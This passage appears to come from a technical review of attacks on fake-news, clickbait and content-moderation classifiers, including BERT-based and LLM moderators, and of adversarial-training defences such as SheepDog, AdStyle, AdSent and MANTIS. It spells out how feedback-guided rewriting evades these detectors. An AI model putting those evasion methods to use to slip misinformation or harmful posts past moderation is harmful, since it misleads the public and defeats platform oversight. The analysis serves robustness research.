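Character edits avoid the labelling problem because the headline still reads the same, so a clickbait headline remains clickbait. These edits can fool fine-tuned clickbait classifiers, including BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. But as with fake news, a classifier's resistance to character edits is little evidence that it would resist a change of tone.

Chawla and colleagues tested ClickGuard, a detector that combines BERT with counts of features such as pronouns and question marks, on headlines altered in five ways. Its predictions changed by an average of 0.066 for synonyms, 0.068 for typing errors, 0.071 for randomly deleted words, 0.078 for removed function words and 0.079 for shuffled words. In versions of the model that used only the counted features, predictions changed by 0.42 to 0.48.

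An average shift of 0.07 doesn't show how many verdicts changed. Every headline's score might have moved by 0.07, which would change few verdicts if most scores were near 0 or 1. Or 7% of the headlines might have gone from certain clickbait to certain non-clickbait while the rest kept the same score. The edits were also generic, whereas an attacker would look for edits that fool the classifier.

Other results from the same study suggest that a change of tone would be a harder test. When the researchers shuffled the values of question marks, exclamation marks, pronouns or headline length among headlines, F1 fell by more than 0.09. A formal rewrite changes these same features. The counted features alone, without BERT, gave 88% accuracy. Chawla and colleagues did not test ClickGuard on rewrites by a language model.

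Clickbait classifiers often disagree even on unaltered headlines. Molina and colleagues ran four of them on 371 headlines from reliable and unreliable sources. All four assigned the same label to only 175 headlines (47%), and that label was "clickbait" for 139 of them. Any two classifiers agreed on 64% to 78% of the headlines.

Some of that agreement is due to chance, because all four flagged most of the headlines. The published figures are detailed enough to correct for this. If two classifiers both flag a share $a$ of the headlines and both pass a share $b$, the shares they flag individually, $p_1$ and $p_2$, satisfy

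$$p_1+p_2=1+a-b.$$

Combining the equations for different pairs gives flagging rates of 72%, 74%, 60% and 60%. At these rates, Cohen's kappa for the six pairs ranges from 0.21 to 0.52. All six values are lower than the kappas for the human annotators in *YTClickbait21K*, though the material was different.

The two classifiers trained on human labels agreed most often. The other two were trained on labels based on the source, so everything from BuzzFeed, for instance, counted as clickbait and everything from the Wall Street Journal did not. Molina and colleagues conclude that each classifier applies a different definition of clickbait, although all four had high accuracy in their own tests. A rewrite that gets past one classifier may therefore fail against another because the two detect different things, even if they are equally robust.

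## Repeated attempts: rewriting guided by the classifier's answers

Submitting several versions of a text gives an attacker two advantages over the one-pass attacks above. Each version is another chance to pass, and the classifier's answers can guide the next one. A good test measures these effects separately, because a platform can limit the number of chances by counting submissions, while the value of the guidance depends on how much the classifier's answers reveal.

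### Searching word by word

BERT-ATTACK, the word-replacement method used for comparison in InCrediblAE, works in two stages. It first removes one word at a time and gets a new score from the classifier. If $s(x)$ is the score of the original text and $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$, the importance of that word is

$$I_i=s(x)-s(x_{-i}).$$

It then goes through the words in order of importance, tries replacements that a language model rates as likely in each position, and stops when the classifier's answer changes.

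The first stage alone costs one query per word. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* ran BERT-ATTACK with a limit of 50 queries per text on the BODEGA benchmark. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Know Thine Enemy*, ran it on the same tasks without that limit. These are the results against BERT:

| Task | Average length | Verdicts changed, 50 queries | Verdicts changed, no such limit | Average queries, no such limit |
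|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Propaganda | 24 words | 35% | 70% | 80 |
| Fact checking | 41 words | 31% | 77% | 147 |
| Rumours | 320 words | 5% | 44% | 774 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 words | 0% | 97% | 648 |

Ranking the words in a propaganda sentence uses about half of the 50 queries, but ranking those in a news article uses all of them before the attack can replace a single word. The 0% for hyperpartisan news is therefore due to the number of queries the attack needs and doesn't show that the classifier is robust. Choosing words at random instead of ranking them raised that figure to 11%, but lowered the figure for fact checking from 31% to 17%.

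BeamAttack, the TextTrojaners team's entry in InCrediblAE, also replaces words but uses *beam search*, which keeps several partly edited versions and extends each of them instead of committing to the best single edit. This can find edits that work only in combination, but it takes more queries. With 50 queries, BeamAttack changed 24% of BERT's verdicts on propaganda, 10% on fact checking, 4% on rumours and none on hyperpartisan news, even at the narrowest search setting its developers had considered.

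### TREPAT: taking a rewrite apart

TREPAT, the attack that the same paper introduces, takes its edits from a language model's rewrites and needs fewer queries. It has four steps.

1. It splits the text into sentences, and long sentences into phrases of at least 60 characters, because small language models tend to drop content from longer passages.
2. A language model rephrases each fragment several times.
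3. An alignment algorithm compares each rephrasing with the original and breaks it into separate changes. TREPAT discards changes that only add or only delete words, and those that replace more than two thirds of the fragment or a third of the whole text.
4. Beam search applies the remaining changes one by one, keeping the five versions that lower the classifier's score most. If it runs out of changes, the language model rephrases the best version so far.

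The paper's example is the sentence "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent." The model returned "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease." It changed "rise of" to "surge in", "is resulting in" to "has caused", and "discontent" to "unease". TREPAT can apply these three changes in seven combinations.

Suppose the classifier flags anything scoring above 0.50, the original scores 0.90, and the three changes on their own lower that to 0.86, 0.74 and 0.65. If the second and third together lower it to 0.47, the search stops and leaves "rise of" unchanged. Twenty changes allow more than a million combinations, so for longer texts the search can try only a small fraction of them.

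A simpler version of TREPAT skips the third and fourth steps and submits the rephrasings whole. The table shows how many verdicts each version changed with 50 queries, next to the best of the three word-replacement attacks.

| Task | Attack | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Propaganda | TREPAT, whole rephrasings | 75% | 56% | 73% | 75% |
| | TREPAT, small changes | 55% | 39% | 49% | 39% |
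| | Best word replacement | 48% | 35% | 44% | 36% |
| Fact checking | TREPAT, whole rephrasings | 79% | 64% | 57% | 55% |
| | TREPAT, small changes | 58% | 44% | 33% | 34% |
| | Best word replacement | 33% | 31% | 32% | 33% |
| Rumours | TREPAT, whole rephrasings | 29% | 17% | 22% | 22% |
| | TREPAT, small changes | 21% | 14% | 18% | 18% |
| | Best word replacement | 9% | 6% | 16% | 11% |
| Hyperpartisan news | TREPAT, whole rephrasings | 43% | 30% | 23% | 23% |
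| | TREPAT, small changes | 21% | 19% | 15% | 13% |
| | Best word replacement | 15% | 11% | 28% | 20% |

These appear to be untargeted results, so they include acceptable texts that the classifier newly flagged and are not evasion rates.

Whole rephrasings changed the most verdicts in 15 of the 16 cases, but on propaganda their semantic similarity to the originals was only 0.41 to 0.56, compared with 0.71 to 0.75 for the small changes. Some of the rephrased sentences may have lost the loaded language that made them propaganda. On hyperpartisan news, even TREPAT's successful "whole rephrasings" left about 98% of the characters in place, so these results are weak evidence of how the classifiers would handle a fully rewritten article.

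The fact-checking figures have a different weakness, because the attack may edit the Wikipedia evidence as well as the claim. In one published example, the claim is that Colin Kaepernick starts for the San Francisco 49ers, and TREPAT removed the team's name from the evidence without changing the claim. After such an edit, a changed verdict may be correct, and in any case someone posting a claim can't edit the evidence a platform holds.

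Six open language models of one to nine billion parameters gave similar scores, and the smallest did best on rumours and hyperpartisan news, so this attack needs little computing power. Tone mattered somewhat more than the choice of model. Asking for an informal style worked best on news, propaganda and encyclopaedic text, while a formal style worked best on tweets. On hyperpartisan news, the BODEGA score rose from 0.14 with plain rephrasing to 0.18 with the informal style.

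### From 10 queries to 250

The choice of 50 queries is based on an estimate that social media platforms let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day. The estimate comes from the help pages of posting tools, since platforms don't publish their limits. It applies to a single account, so an attacker with 20 accounts would have many more attempts.

The paper also tested budgets of 10, 100 and 250 queries, but reports the results only as BODEGA scores averaged over all tasks and classifiers. Both versions of TREPAT were clearly ahead from 10 to 100 queries. At 250, BeamAttack began to benefit from its more exhaustive search. A ranking of attacks therefore holds only for a given budget, and a classifier that looks safe against word replacement at 50 queries may not be safe at 250. The average mixes sentences with whole articles, so it doesn't show at what budget the change happens for either.

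TREPAT needs the classifier's probability scores, although the paper's diagram of the method mentions a binary label. Its beam search ranks rewritten versions by how much they lower the probability of the original verdict, and an "accepted" or "rejected" decision doesn't include that probability. The researchers deliberately designed it this way so that a platform could test its own classifier with TREPAT, but an outsider who sees only decisions couldn't use it as it stands.

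### What people thought of the edits

Two linguists compared TREPAT's successful edits with those of the best word-replacement attack for the same task and classifier. They saw 350 pairs, without knowing which attack had produced which text, and chose which text better preserved the meaning and which sounded more natural. The table shows how often they preferred TREPAT, excluding pairs without a clear choice.

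| Task | Pairs | Better meaning | More natural |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Propaganda | 165 | 64% | 53% |
| Fact checking | 100 | 66% | 40% |
| Rumours | 41 | 69% | 52% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 44 | 75% | 59% |

A preference for TREPAT shows only that the other version was worse. Human readers in InCrediblAE had rejected most of the rewrites from the leading word-replacement attacks, so TREPAT's version could be better than one of those and still change the claim. Where both linguists made a clear choice on the same pair, they agreed 75% of the time on meaning and 63% on naturalness. Two people choosing at random would agree about half the time, so the judgements of naturalness are weak evidence.

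The examples show each method's typical faults. In a sentence about the *Guardian* retreating from a story, BERT-ATTACK replaced the newspaper's name with "forward". TREPAT harmlessly changed "verified facts" to "confirmed data", but it also produced the ungrammatical "it revised". In a statement that the mythical horse Sleipnir has eight legs, BERT-ATTACK changed the number to six, while TREPAT wrote "eight hooves!". The language models also tended to replace crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms, most of which TREPAT's filter discarded as too large a change.

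### XARELLO: learning one classifier's weaknesses

XARELLO, the attack in *Know Thine Enemy*, learns from earlier attempts against the same classifier, whereas BERT-ATTACK and TREPAT start from scratch with every text. Przybyła and colleagues were thinking of an organisation that spreads misinformation for years and learns how a platform moderates content.

XARELLO uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones bring a reward. Each action replaces one word, or part of a word, with one of 20 candidates from a language model. The reward is how far the classifier's score moves towards the other verdict, or 1 if the verdict changes. During an adaptation phase, a neural network learns to predict the reward of every possible replacement. In the attack phase, the network stops learning and picks the replacements with the highest predicted reward. Like TREPAT,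 XARELLO needs the classifier's scores.

Running the same attack with and without adaptation isolates the value of experience. These are the results against BERT, again for misleading and acceptable texts together:

| Task | Changed, unadapted | Queries | Changed, adapted | Queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Propaganda | 77% | 90 | 96% | 30 |
| Fact checking | 86% | 74 | 99.5% | 7 |
| Rumours | 33% | 764 | 44% | 632 |
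| Hyperpartisan news | 56% | 600 | 58% | 564 |

On short texts, XARELLO needed far fewer queries after learning from earlier attempts. On news articles this learning hardly helped, and BERT-ATTACK did much better. An article can have more than 10,000 possible replacements, and the adaptation phase allowed only five edits per attempt, so XARELLO rarely changed a verdict and had little to learn from. Gemma 2B, the largest classifier in this test, was no safer than the others. Adapted XARELLO changed about 99% of Gemma 2B's verdicts on propaganda and fact checking, with an average of 15 queries for propaganda and 7 for fact checking.

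The query counts appear to leave out the adaptation phase. For fact checking, XARELLO went through 3,200 texts 20 times, making between 5 and 25 edits to each text every time. If each edit needed one query, adaptation took between 320,000 and 1.6 million queries. The adapted version uses about 139 fewer queries per text than BERT-ATTACK, so even at the lower figure an attacker would have to attack some 2,300 texts to make up for the queries used in adaptation. Few platforms would answer that many queries, and an update to the classifier could make the adaptation useless. A tester who owns the classifier faces neither problem, so XARELLO is better suited to finding weaknesses than to estimating what outsiders can do.

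XARELLO's edits also often damage the text. Przybyła and colleagues examined 67 successful attacks on propaganda sentences and found that it relied heavily on replacing parts of words, turning "hypocritically" into "hypoclipically" and "vocations" into "vassations". Readers may overlook the first change but are unlikely to miss the second. XARELLO also replaced charged words with bland ones, such as "injustice" with "work", which may have removed the propaganda itself.

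### Ten attempts against systems that look up evidence

Some detectors search for evidence about a claim and then compare the claim with what they find. A rewrite can mislead these detectors by making them retrieve the wrong evidence or by making the right evidence harder to match with the claim. The attacker sees only the final verdict, so they can't tell which step failed.

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, April 2026) reports a test of four such systems with only true-or-false answers and ten queries per claim. It describes the same experiment as the 2025 CAMOUFLAGE preprint by Bethany, Chiang and two colleagues. All 28 success rates are identical in the two papers, so the later one is not a replication.

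The attack uses two language-model agents, both running GPT-4o. The first rewrites the claim. If the rewrite fails, the second uses the fact-checking system's verdict and the results of the meaning checks to revise the first agent's instructions for the next attempt. The test used 500 political statements that PolitiFact had fact-checked, about 85% of them false. Among the systems attacked, Verifact combines Google Search with GPT-4o-mini, and ICL combines Google Search with the open model Qwen2-VL-72B. Perplexity's Sonar is a commercial model with live web search. ClaimBuster, an older system, looks for matching words.

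The success rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong. In the table, "same instructions" means the first agent had up to ten attempts but its instructions never changed. The last two columns show what the second agent added when it saw only the latest attempt or the full history.

| System | Accuracy before | Best word-level attack | Same instructions | Latest attempt | Full history |
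|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 1.16% | 14.55% | 18.14% | 19.95% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 3.90% | 20.11% | 25.00% | 30.35% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 2.18% | 35.92% | 39.56% | 40.34% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 26.56% | 95.02% | 93.05% | 97.02% |

Most of the success came from rewriting the claim up to ten times without learning from failed attempts. Using the classifier's answers to guide the rewrites added about 10 points against ICL, 5 against Perplexity and 4 against Verifact.

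The test attacked true claims as well as false ones, but the published scores make it possible to estimate the evasion rate for false claims alone. Let $r_F$ and $r_T$ be the shares of false and true claims that a system labelled correctly before the attack. Accuracy $A$ and macro recall $M$ (the average recall over the two classes) are then

$$A=0.85\,r_F+0.15\,r_T,\qquad M=\frac{r_F+r_T}{2}.$$

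For Perplexity, $A=0.862$ and $M=0.662$ give $r_F\approx0.95$ and $r_T\approx0.38$. The attack therefore started from about 403 false claims and 28 true ones, and changed 86 verdicts. The evasion rate is 14% if all 28 true claims were among those 86, and 21% if none were. The same calculation gives 25% to 33% for ICL and 36% to 43% for Verifact. The published rates are therefore close to evasion rates, although this does not account for any claims whose meaning changed.

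ClaimBuster's 97% means something different because the system often answered that it didn't have enough information, which the CAMOUFLAGE preprint counted as a wrong verdict. Failing to find evidence about a false claim is not the same as calling it true. Depending on its policy, a platform might publish such claims or send them to a moderator. Including ClaimBuster raises the preprint's average success rate from 30% to 46.92%.

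### How much of the gap comes from rewriting

The best word-level attack reached only 3.90% on the three newer systems, compared with 19.95% to 40.34% for the two-agent attack. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The four word-level attacks need scores, which these systems don't provide, so the researchers prepared them against a substitute RoBERTa classifier that retrieves no evidence. Their low rates partly reflect how poorly edits made for RoBERTa transfer to a different kind of system.

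Bethany and colleagues argue that rewriting whole claims is the better method because the version with fixed instructions does well without any optimisation. But that version also submitted its rewrites directly to the target and stopped at the first success, an advantage the word-level attacks didn't have while choosing their edits. Bethany and colleagues describe several word-level attacks that need only labels, but didn't test them. Rewriting whole claims may well be the better method, but this experiment can't show by how much.

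A second missing control is to submit every original claim as often as its rewrites. This would show how often verdicts change by chance, since language models and live search can return different verdicts for the same text. If a system reversed its verdict at random on 2% of submissions, ten submissions of an unchanged claim would have an 18% chance of producing at least one reversal, which would count as a success. The low success rates for word-level attacks suggest that such reversals were rare, but the papers don't report how many queries those attacks sent to each system.

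Between 60% and 75% of the successes came within the first four attempts. If every claim had the same chance of getting through at every attempt, that share would be only 43% to 46%. Some claims are evidently much easier to disguise than others, so later attempts increasingly go to the difficult ones. The 2026 paper predicts that going beyond ten queries would add fewer than two percentage points to the success rate, whereas the 2025 preprint predicted that the rate could rise further, but neither tested more than ten.

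According to the published procedure, the attack queries the classifier even when a rewrite has already failed the meaning checks. An attacker who discarded those rewrites before querying would use all ten queries on usable ones and could therefore succeed more often.

### Which systems resisted, and which rewrites got through

Bethany and colleagues link resistance to how a system finds evidence, how closely it connects the search with the final judgement, and how accurate it was to begin with. The evidence for the first is the contrast between ClaimBuster, which matches words, and the other three systems, which search the live web. A reworded claim shares fewer words with the stored fact-check, so it makes sense that word matching would fail.

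The evidence for the other two features is weaker. ICL was less accurate than Verifact on the original claims (71% against 82%), yet resisted the attack better. This may be partly because the attack starts only from correct verdicts, so a less accurate system is tested only on the claims it found easy. The researchers didn't measure how closely search and judgement are connected. The four systems also differ in language model, search and design, so the study can't establish which feature matters. Establishing that would require changing one part of a single system at a time.

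The successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and much harder to read. Their scores on the Flesch scale, where higher means easier, fell from 64 to between 40 and 43, roughly from school level to college level. The study didn't compare successful and failed rewrites, so it can't show that being harder to read helped them succeed. Failed rewrites may have been just as hard to read, since the first agent's instructions, according to the preprint, called for subtle complexity.

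The rewrites also used more hedging words, such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Some of the successes may therefore have changed the claim's meaning, because a rewrite that turns a fact into a rumour can pass the attack's automatic meaning checks. Three annotators helped to set the similarity thresholds for those checks using 200 pairs, but nobody checked the successful rewrites. If one in five of the roughly 166 successes against Verifact had weakened the claim, excluding them would lower the attack's success rate from 40% to 32%.

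The researchers then had GPT-4o simplify the successful rewrites, including removing ambiguous qualifiers, before running the systems on them. The success rate fell to 11% for ICL, 21% for Verifact, 10% for Perplexity and 58% for ClaimBuster. This supports the idea that complicated wording helped the attack, but simplification may have made hedged claims certain again as well as easier to read. The attack was also not adapted to the simplifier, and the papers don't report how simplification affects accuracy on ordinary claims.

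### Feedback against general language models

*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated rewriting against zero-shot detectors. The attacker saw only the detector's labels and had up to eight rounds of feedback. One task used false statements from LIAR, the collection of politicians' statements that Das and Dodge also used. In the simpler version of the attack, a language model is told only whether its last rewrite fooled the detector and was similar enough to the original. In the more complex one, one model suggests why the detector reached its verdict and another turns that explanation into new instructions.

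Against GPT-4o, the simpler version succeeded on 63% of the statements that GPT-4o had originally labelled correctly, and the elaborate one on 65%. The percentages fit a sample of 84 statements, which would make the difference two statements. The explanations therefore seem to have added little, at least for fake news. Across all tasks, the elaborate version cost about 7 cents per text and the simpler one 1.5 cents.

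Against Llama-3-70B, both versions succeeded every time when Llama also wrote the rewrites and judged their similarity. When GPT-4o wrote and judged the rewrites instead, the elaborate version's success rate fell to 61%. Llama's lenient scoring probably accounts for some of the difference, because on the spam tasks it gave high similarity scores to rewrites that had lost much of their content. Sultana and colleagues also acknowledge that some fake-news rewrites added fictional scenarios and still received high scores. A statement moved into fiction no longer makes the original claim about the world, so the true evasion rate must be lower than the reported one, by an unknown amount.

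*EvoHarmBench* (August 2026) tests newer models, though on Chinese posts involving pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and illicit advertising, not misinformation. Seven leading models acting as moderators, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed an average of 38.4% of the original posts and 80.3% after 12 rounds of rewriting. The 38.4% is not a normal miss rate, because the original posts had already escaped moderation on real platforms. The attacker also saw the moderator's written reasons as well as its verdict, which is more help than most platforms give.

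The benchmark also tested whether rewrites developed against one model work on another, as they would have to if an attacker practised on a substitute. Rewrites evolved against one of the three named models got past the other two 49% to 55% of the time. These models already missed 32% to 37% of the original posts, so the gain was 14 to 21 points, roughly half the 36 to 41 points gained by attacking the model directly.

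Results also depended heavily on the model that wrote the rewrites. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, the success rate was 73% when DeepSeek-V3.2 ran the attack, 40% with Qwen3-32B and 12% with GPT-5.5, which refused, warned or wrote compliant text in 79% of cases. When the attacking model often refuses, many failed attacks are not evidence that the classifier works, so refusals should be reported separately.

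## Training on rewritten examples

A tester who has run the attacks above ends up with a collection of texts that fooled the detector, along with their correct labels. *Adversarial training* puts such texts into the training data. Let $\ell_\theta(x,y)$ be the loss, the penalty for a detector with parameters $\theta$ on a text $x$ with correct label $y$, and let $V(x)$ be a set of rewrites that keep the claim of $x$. The aim is to find the parameters that make the average worst case as mild as possible:

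$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{v\in V(x_i)}\ell_\theta(v,y_i).$$

Developers of text classifiers have to generate whole rewrites and choose among them. In image recognition, developers can calculate which small change to each pixel would most mislead the classifier, but words can't be changed by small amounts, because there is nothing halfway between "pulped" and "recycled". The four methods below differ mainly in how they choose the rewrites. All four use rewrites of both real and fake articles, because a detector trained on rewrites of only the fakes could learn to treat machine-written prose as a sign of fake news.

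### SheepDog: fixed tones and matching predictions

Wu and colleagues chose the tones for SheepDog in advance. For each training article, GPT-3.5 writes one version in a tone typical of reliable sources ("objective and professional" or "neutral") and one in a tone typical of unreliable sources ("emotionally triggering" or "sensational"). RoBERTa then makes a prediction for the original, $p$, and for the two rewrites, $p_R$ and $p_F$. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

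$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{news}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[D(p_R,p)+D(p_F,p)\bigr].$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions agree and grows as they move apart. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{news}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on the original article. Without it, a detector could minimise $\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}$ by labelling every article real. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}}$ trains the detector to predict which of four faults, such as a lack of credible sources, GPT-3.5 found in a fake article. Real articles count as having none of these faults.

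Suppose the detector gives the original version of the invented Norvale story about pulped library books a 95% probability of being fake, the objective version 35% and the sensational version 98%. The classification loss on the original is only 0.05 because the detector already handles it well. The divergences from the original's prediction are 0.82 for the objective version and 0.02 for the sensational one, and the style loss is their average, 0.42. Training on these two losses would therefore mainly narrow the gap between the detector's predictions for the original and objective versions.

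Wu and colleagues tested SheepDog on fakes in the style of CNN and real articles in the style of the National Enquirer. They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered (macro-F1):

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain RoBERTa | 76.17 | 71.00 | 52.47 |
| SheepDog without rewrites | 76.71 | 70.98 | 53.27 |
| SheepDog without fault prediction | 80.73 | 73.74 | 84.83 |
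| SheepDog in full | 80.99 | 74.45 | 85.63 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the rewrites. It is very large on LUN, where detectors had relied most on style, and modest elsewhere. On PolitiFact, the attack still lowers SheepDog's score by 7.4 points, compared with 11.2 for plain RoBERTa.

Training on simple paraphrases helps less. Another detector in the study, a BERT trained on articles translated into another language and back, scored 62.2 on LUN, against 56.4 for ordinary BERT. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found that training on paraphrases gave weak and inconsistent protection. For models that rank search results, it sometimes made other attacks more effective.

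The choice of tones matters more than Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They retrained SheepDog with each of the four possible pairs of tones and called the results stable because every pair beat the best competing detector. But on LUN, the two pairs with "sensational" scored 85.6 and 86.2, about nine points higher than the two with "emotionally triggering", which scored 77.4 and 76.8. The National Enquirer's style could also be called sensational, so the detector may have done better because its training rewrites looked more like the test.

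### AdStyle: searching for prompts that confuse the detector

Park, Han and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection* that fixed tones may miss the detector's real weaknesses, and that the detector may memorise the tones. Their method, AdStyle, looks for new rewriting prompts in each of ten training rounds.

At the start of a round, GPT-3.5 receives a list of earlier prompts with their scores and has to propose different ones that would score lower. It writes 30. AdStyle tries each prompt $c$ on 30 training articles and measures how well the detector still ranks the rewritten fakes above the rewritten real articles:

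$$s_c=\bigl|\,0.5-\mathrm{AUC}_c\,\bigr|.$$

A prompt's score is the distance between the detector's AUC and 0.5, the level of random guessing, so lower scores are better. A prompt that lowers the AUC to 0.6 scores 0.1, and one that leaves it at 0.9 scores 0.4. Park and colleagues aim for an AUC of 0.5 rather than 0 because they expect prompts that reverse the detector's verdicts to have damaged the content.

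AdStyle keeps three of the 30 prompts. It represents each of the 30 as a vector, the average change the prompt causes in BERT's numerical representation of the articles, and multiplies this vector by two weights between 0.1 and 1. One weight is $1-1.8\,s_c$, which is high for confusing prompts. The other depends on how many rewrites keep the original meaning, as judged by GPT-3.5. A procedure from cluster analysis then picks three vectors that lie far apart. Prompts that barely confuse the detector or that often change the meaning have short vectors that lie close together, so the procedure is less likely to pick them. GPT-3.5 applies the three chosen prompts to the whole training set, and the detector trains on the originals and the rewrites.

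The search soon produces prompts for styles unlike ordinary journalism. One from an early round asks for "a malevolent and apocalyptic tone with a sense of impending doom". Few publishers of false stories would want that tone, but Park and colleagues argue that unfamiliar sentences make the detector less dependent on any particular style. AdStyle's rewrites were harder for the detector's underlying language model to predict than SheepDog's, with about twice the perplexity (9.05 against 4.26).

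For the test, Park and colleagues had GPT-3.5 restyle the test articles after CNN, The New York Times, The Sun and the National Enquirer. These are the average AUCs over the four styles:

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | Constraint (COVID-19 posts) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 0.8548 | 0.8453 | 0.8741 |
| SheepDog | 0.9009 | 0.8669 | 0.9630 |
| AdStyle | 0.9399 | 0.8721 | 0.9716 |

On GossipCop, AdStyle scored less than 0.03 higher than the plain detector and only 0.005 higher than SheepDog. It helped most when training data were scarce. With a tenth of the PolitiFact training set, about 62 articles, it scored 0.78, compared with 0.65 for SheepDog and 0.61 for the plain detector.

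AUC is a poor measure of evasion because it reflects only how articles rank against each other. If a prompt pushed every fake article's score below the threshold but real articles scored even lower, AdStyle's search would rate that prompt as harmless. The test also appears to rewrite real and fake articles in the same style, whereas an attacker would rewrite only the fake ones.

When Park and colleagues picked prompts at random from the 30 candidates instead of selecting them by score, the average AUC on PolitiFact fell only from 0.940 to 0.930. With about 155 test articles, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the selection may add nothing. This may be because the scores used for selection are AUCs measured on 30 articles, which are very noisy, with a standard error of about 0.1.

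Removing the list of earlier prompts and scores reduced the AUC much more, to 0.883, which is lower than SheepDog's. Park and colleagues conclude that the language model learns from the scores which prompts confuse the detector. But the list also shows the model which prompts it has already suggested, so removing it may have made the new prompts less varied. Keeping the list but shuffling the scores would show whether the scores or the earlier prompts matter.

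### AdSent: one neutral version of everything

AdSent, the detector proposed in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, is designed to remove tone altogether. A language model rewrites every training article neutrally, and LLaMA-3.1-8B is trained only on these rewrites. Each incoming article is rewritten the same way before it is classified. The training has no loss that compares different versions of an article. AdSent's answers should be stable because angry and cheerful versions of a story should look much the same once they are neutralised.

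Tahmasebi and colleagues offer some support for this. They neutralised articles that they had already rewritten to be positive, negative or neutral. On these articles, LLaMA without any training had a macro-F1 within two points of its score on articles neutralised only once. However, similar overall scores don't prove that each article got the same verdict every time.

On neutral test articles, AdSent's macro-F1 was 87.8 on PolitiFact and 78.3 on GossipCop, compared with 83.0 and 39.6 for SheepDog. The comparison favours AdSent because it was trained on articles neutralised in the same way as the test set. AdSent also uses a model with eight billion parameters, while SheepDog uses the small version of RoBERTa.

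The results on Wu and colleagues' restyled PolitiFact articles are more informative, because AdSent never trained on publisher styles. It scored 84 to 88 on the four test sets, compared with 80 to 82 for SheepDog. It caught 91% to 93% of the fakes in the style of CNN or The New York Times, up from 84% in their original wording. Its losses came from real articles in tabloid style. It recognised only 78% to 82% of these, down from 95.5%. On balance, an attacker who restyled only the fakes would therefore have got fewer of them through. However, the test set had only 45 fakes, so each one counts for more than two percentage points.

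### MANTIS: the hardest rewrite of each article

Unlike SheepDog and AdStyle, *MANTIS* (2026) chooses the hardest rewrite for each article separately. GPT-5-mini first writes six versions of each article. Two change the writing style (mainstream newsroom or popular tabloid), two change the emotion (neutral or intensified) and two change the framing (useful public information or something to react to and share). GPT-5-mini is instructed to change only one of these at a time.

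At each training step, the detector, based on LLaMA-3.1-8B, scores all six versions and trains on the one with the highest loss together with the original:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\ell_\theta(x,y)+(1-\lambda)\max_{v\in V(x)}\ell_\theta(v,y).$$

In the experiments, $\lambda$ was 0.75 for PolitiFact and 0.714 for GossipCop. One training step for the Norvale story might go as follows, with invented probabilities. The loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the detector gives to the correct answer, "fake".

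| Version | Probability of "fake" | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Mainstream newsroom | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Popular tabloid | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Neutral emotion | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Intensified emotion | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Public information | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Attention and engagement | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The newsroom version has the highest loss, so the detector trains on it and the original but not on the other five. The combined loss is 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 1.05, or about 0.30. Each version's push on the detector's score is proportional to its weight times $1-p$, which is 0.04 for the original and 0.16 for the rewrite. The rewrite therefore provides about four fifths of the push with only a quarter of the weight. If the detector later learns to recognise the newsroom version, the neutral one may then have the highest loss and replace it in training.

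The same work introduces a test set, MANTIS-Bench, with three altered versions of each article, one each for style, emotion and framing. The rewrites make fake articles more sober and real ones more sensational. Two annotators checked 60 rewrites, half of them Chinese, and agreed that 58 had kept the claim. The main measure is the *union attack success rate*, the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong for at least one of the three versions. It isn't an evasion rate, because it counts false alarms on real articles as well as missed fakes.

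In the table below, "worst" is the lowest macro-F1 across the three kinds of rewrite, and "union" is the union attack success rate. The two LLaMA rows come from the study's ablation and use the same underlying model as MANTIS.

| Detector | PolitiFact, original | Worst | Union | GossipCop, original | Worst | Union |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RoBERTa | 89.8 | 80.8 | 17.1% | 74.3 | 73.1 | 15.7% |
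| SheepDog | 87.7 | 75.8 | 16.5% | 76.3 | 75.8 | 8.6% |
| AdSent | 89.9 | 86.5 | 8.6% | 78.3 | 73.5 | 12.9% |
| LLaMA, originals only | 93.0 | 88.7 | 11.8% | 77.7 | 75.3 | 9.1% |
| LLaMA, random rewrite | 92.6 | 87.6 | 9.8% | 76.9 | 75.8 | 9.0% |
| MANTIS | 93.5 | 90.0 | 7.5% | 78.6 | 77.4 | 5.1% |

Much of MANTIS's lead over SheepDog on PolitiFact comes from its underlying model, LLaMA, rather than from training on rewrites. LLaMA trained only on original articles beats SheepDog by 13 points on the worst kind of rewrite, and adversarial training adds just over one point. Developers choosing between these methods should therefore first compare them on the same underlying model.

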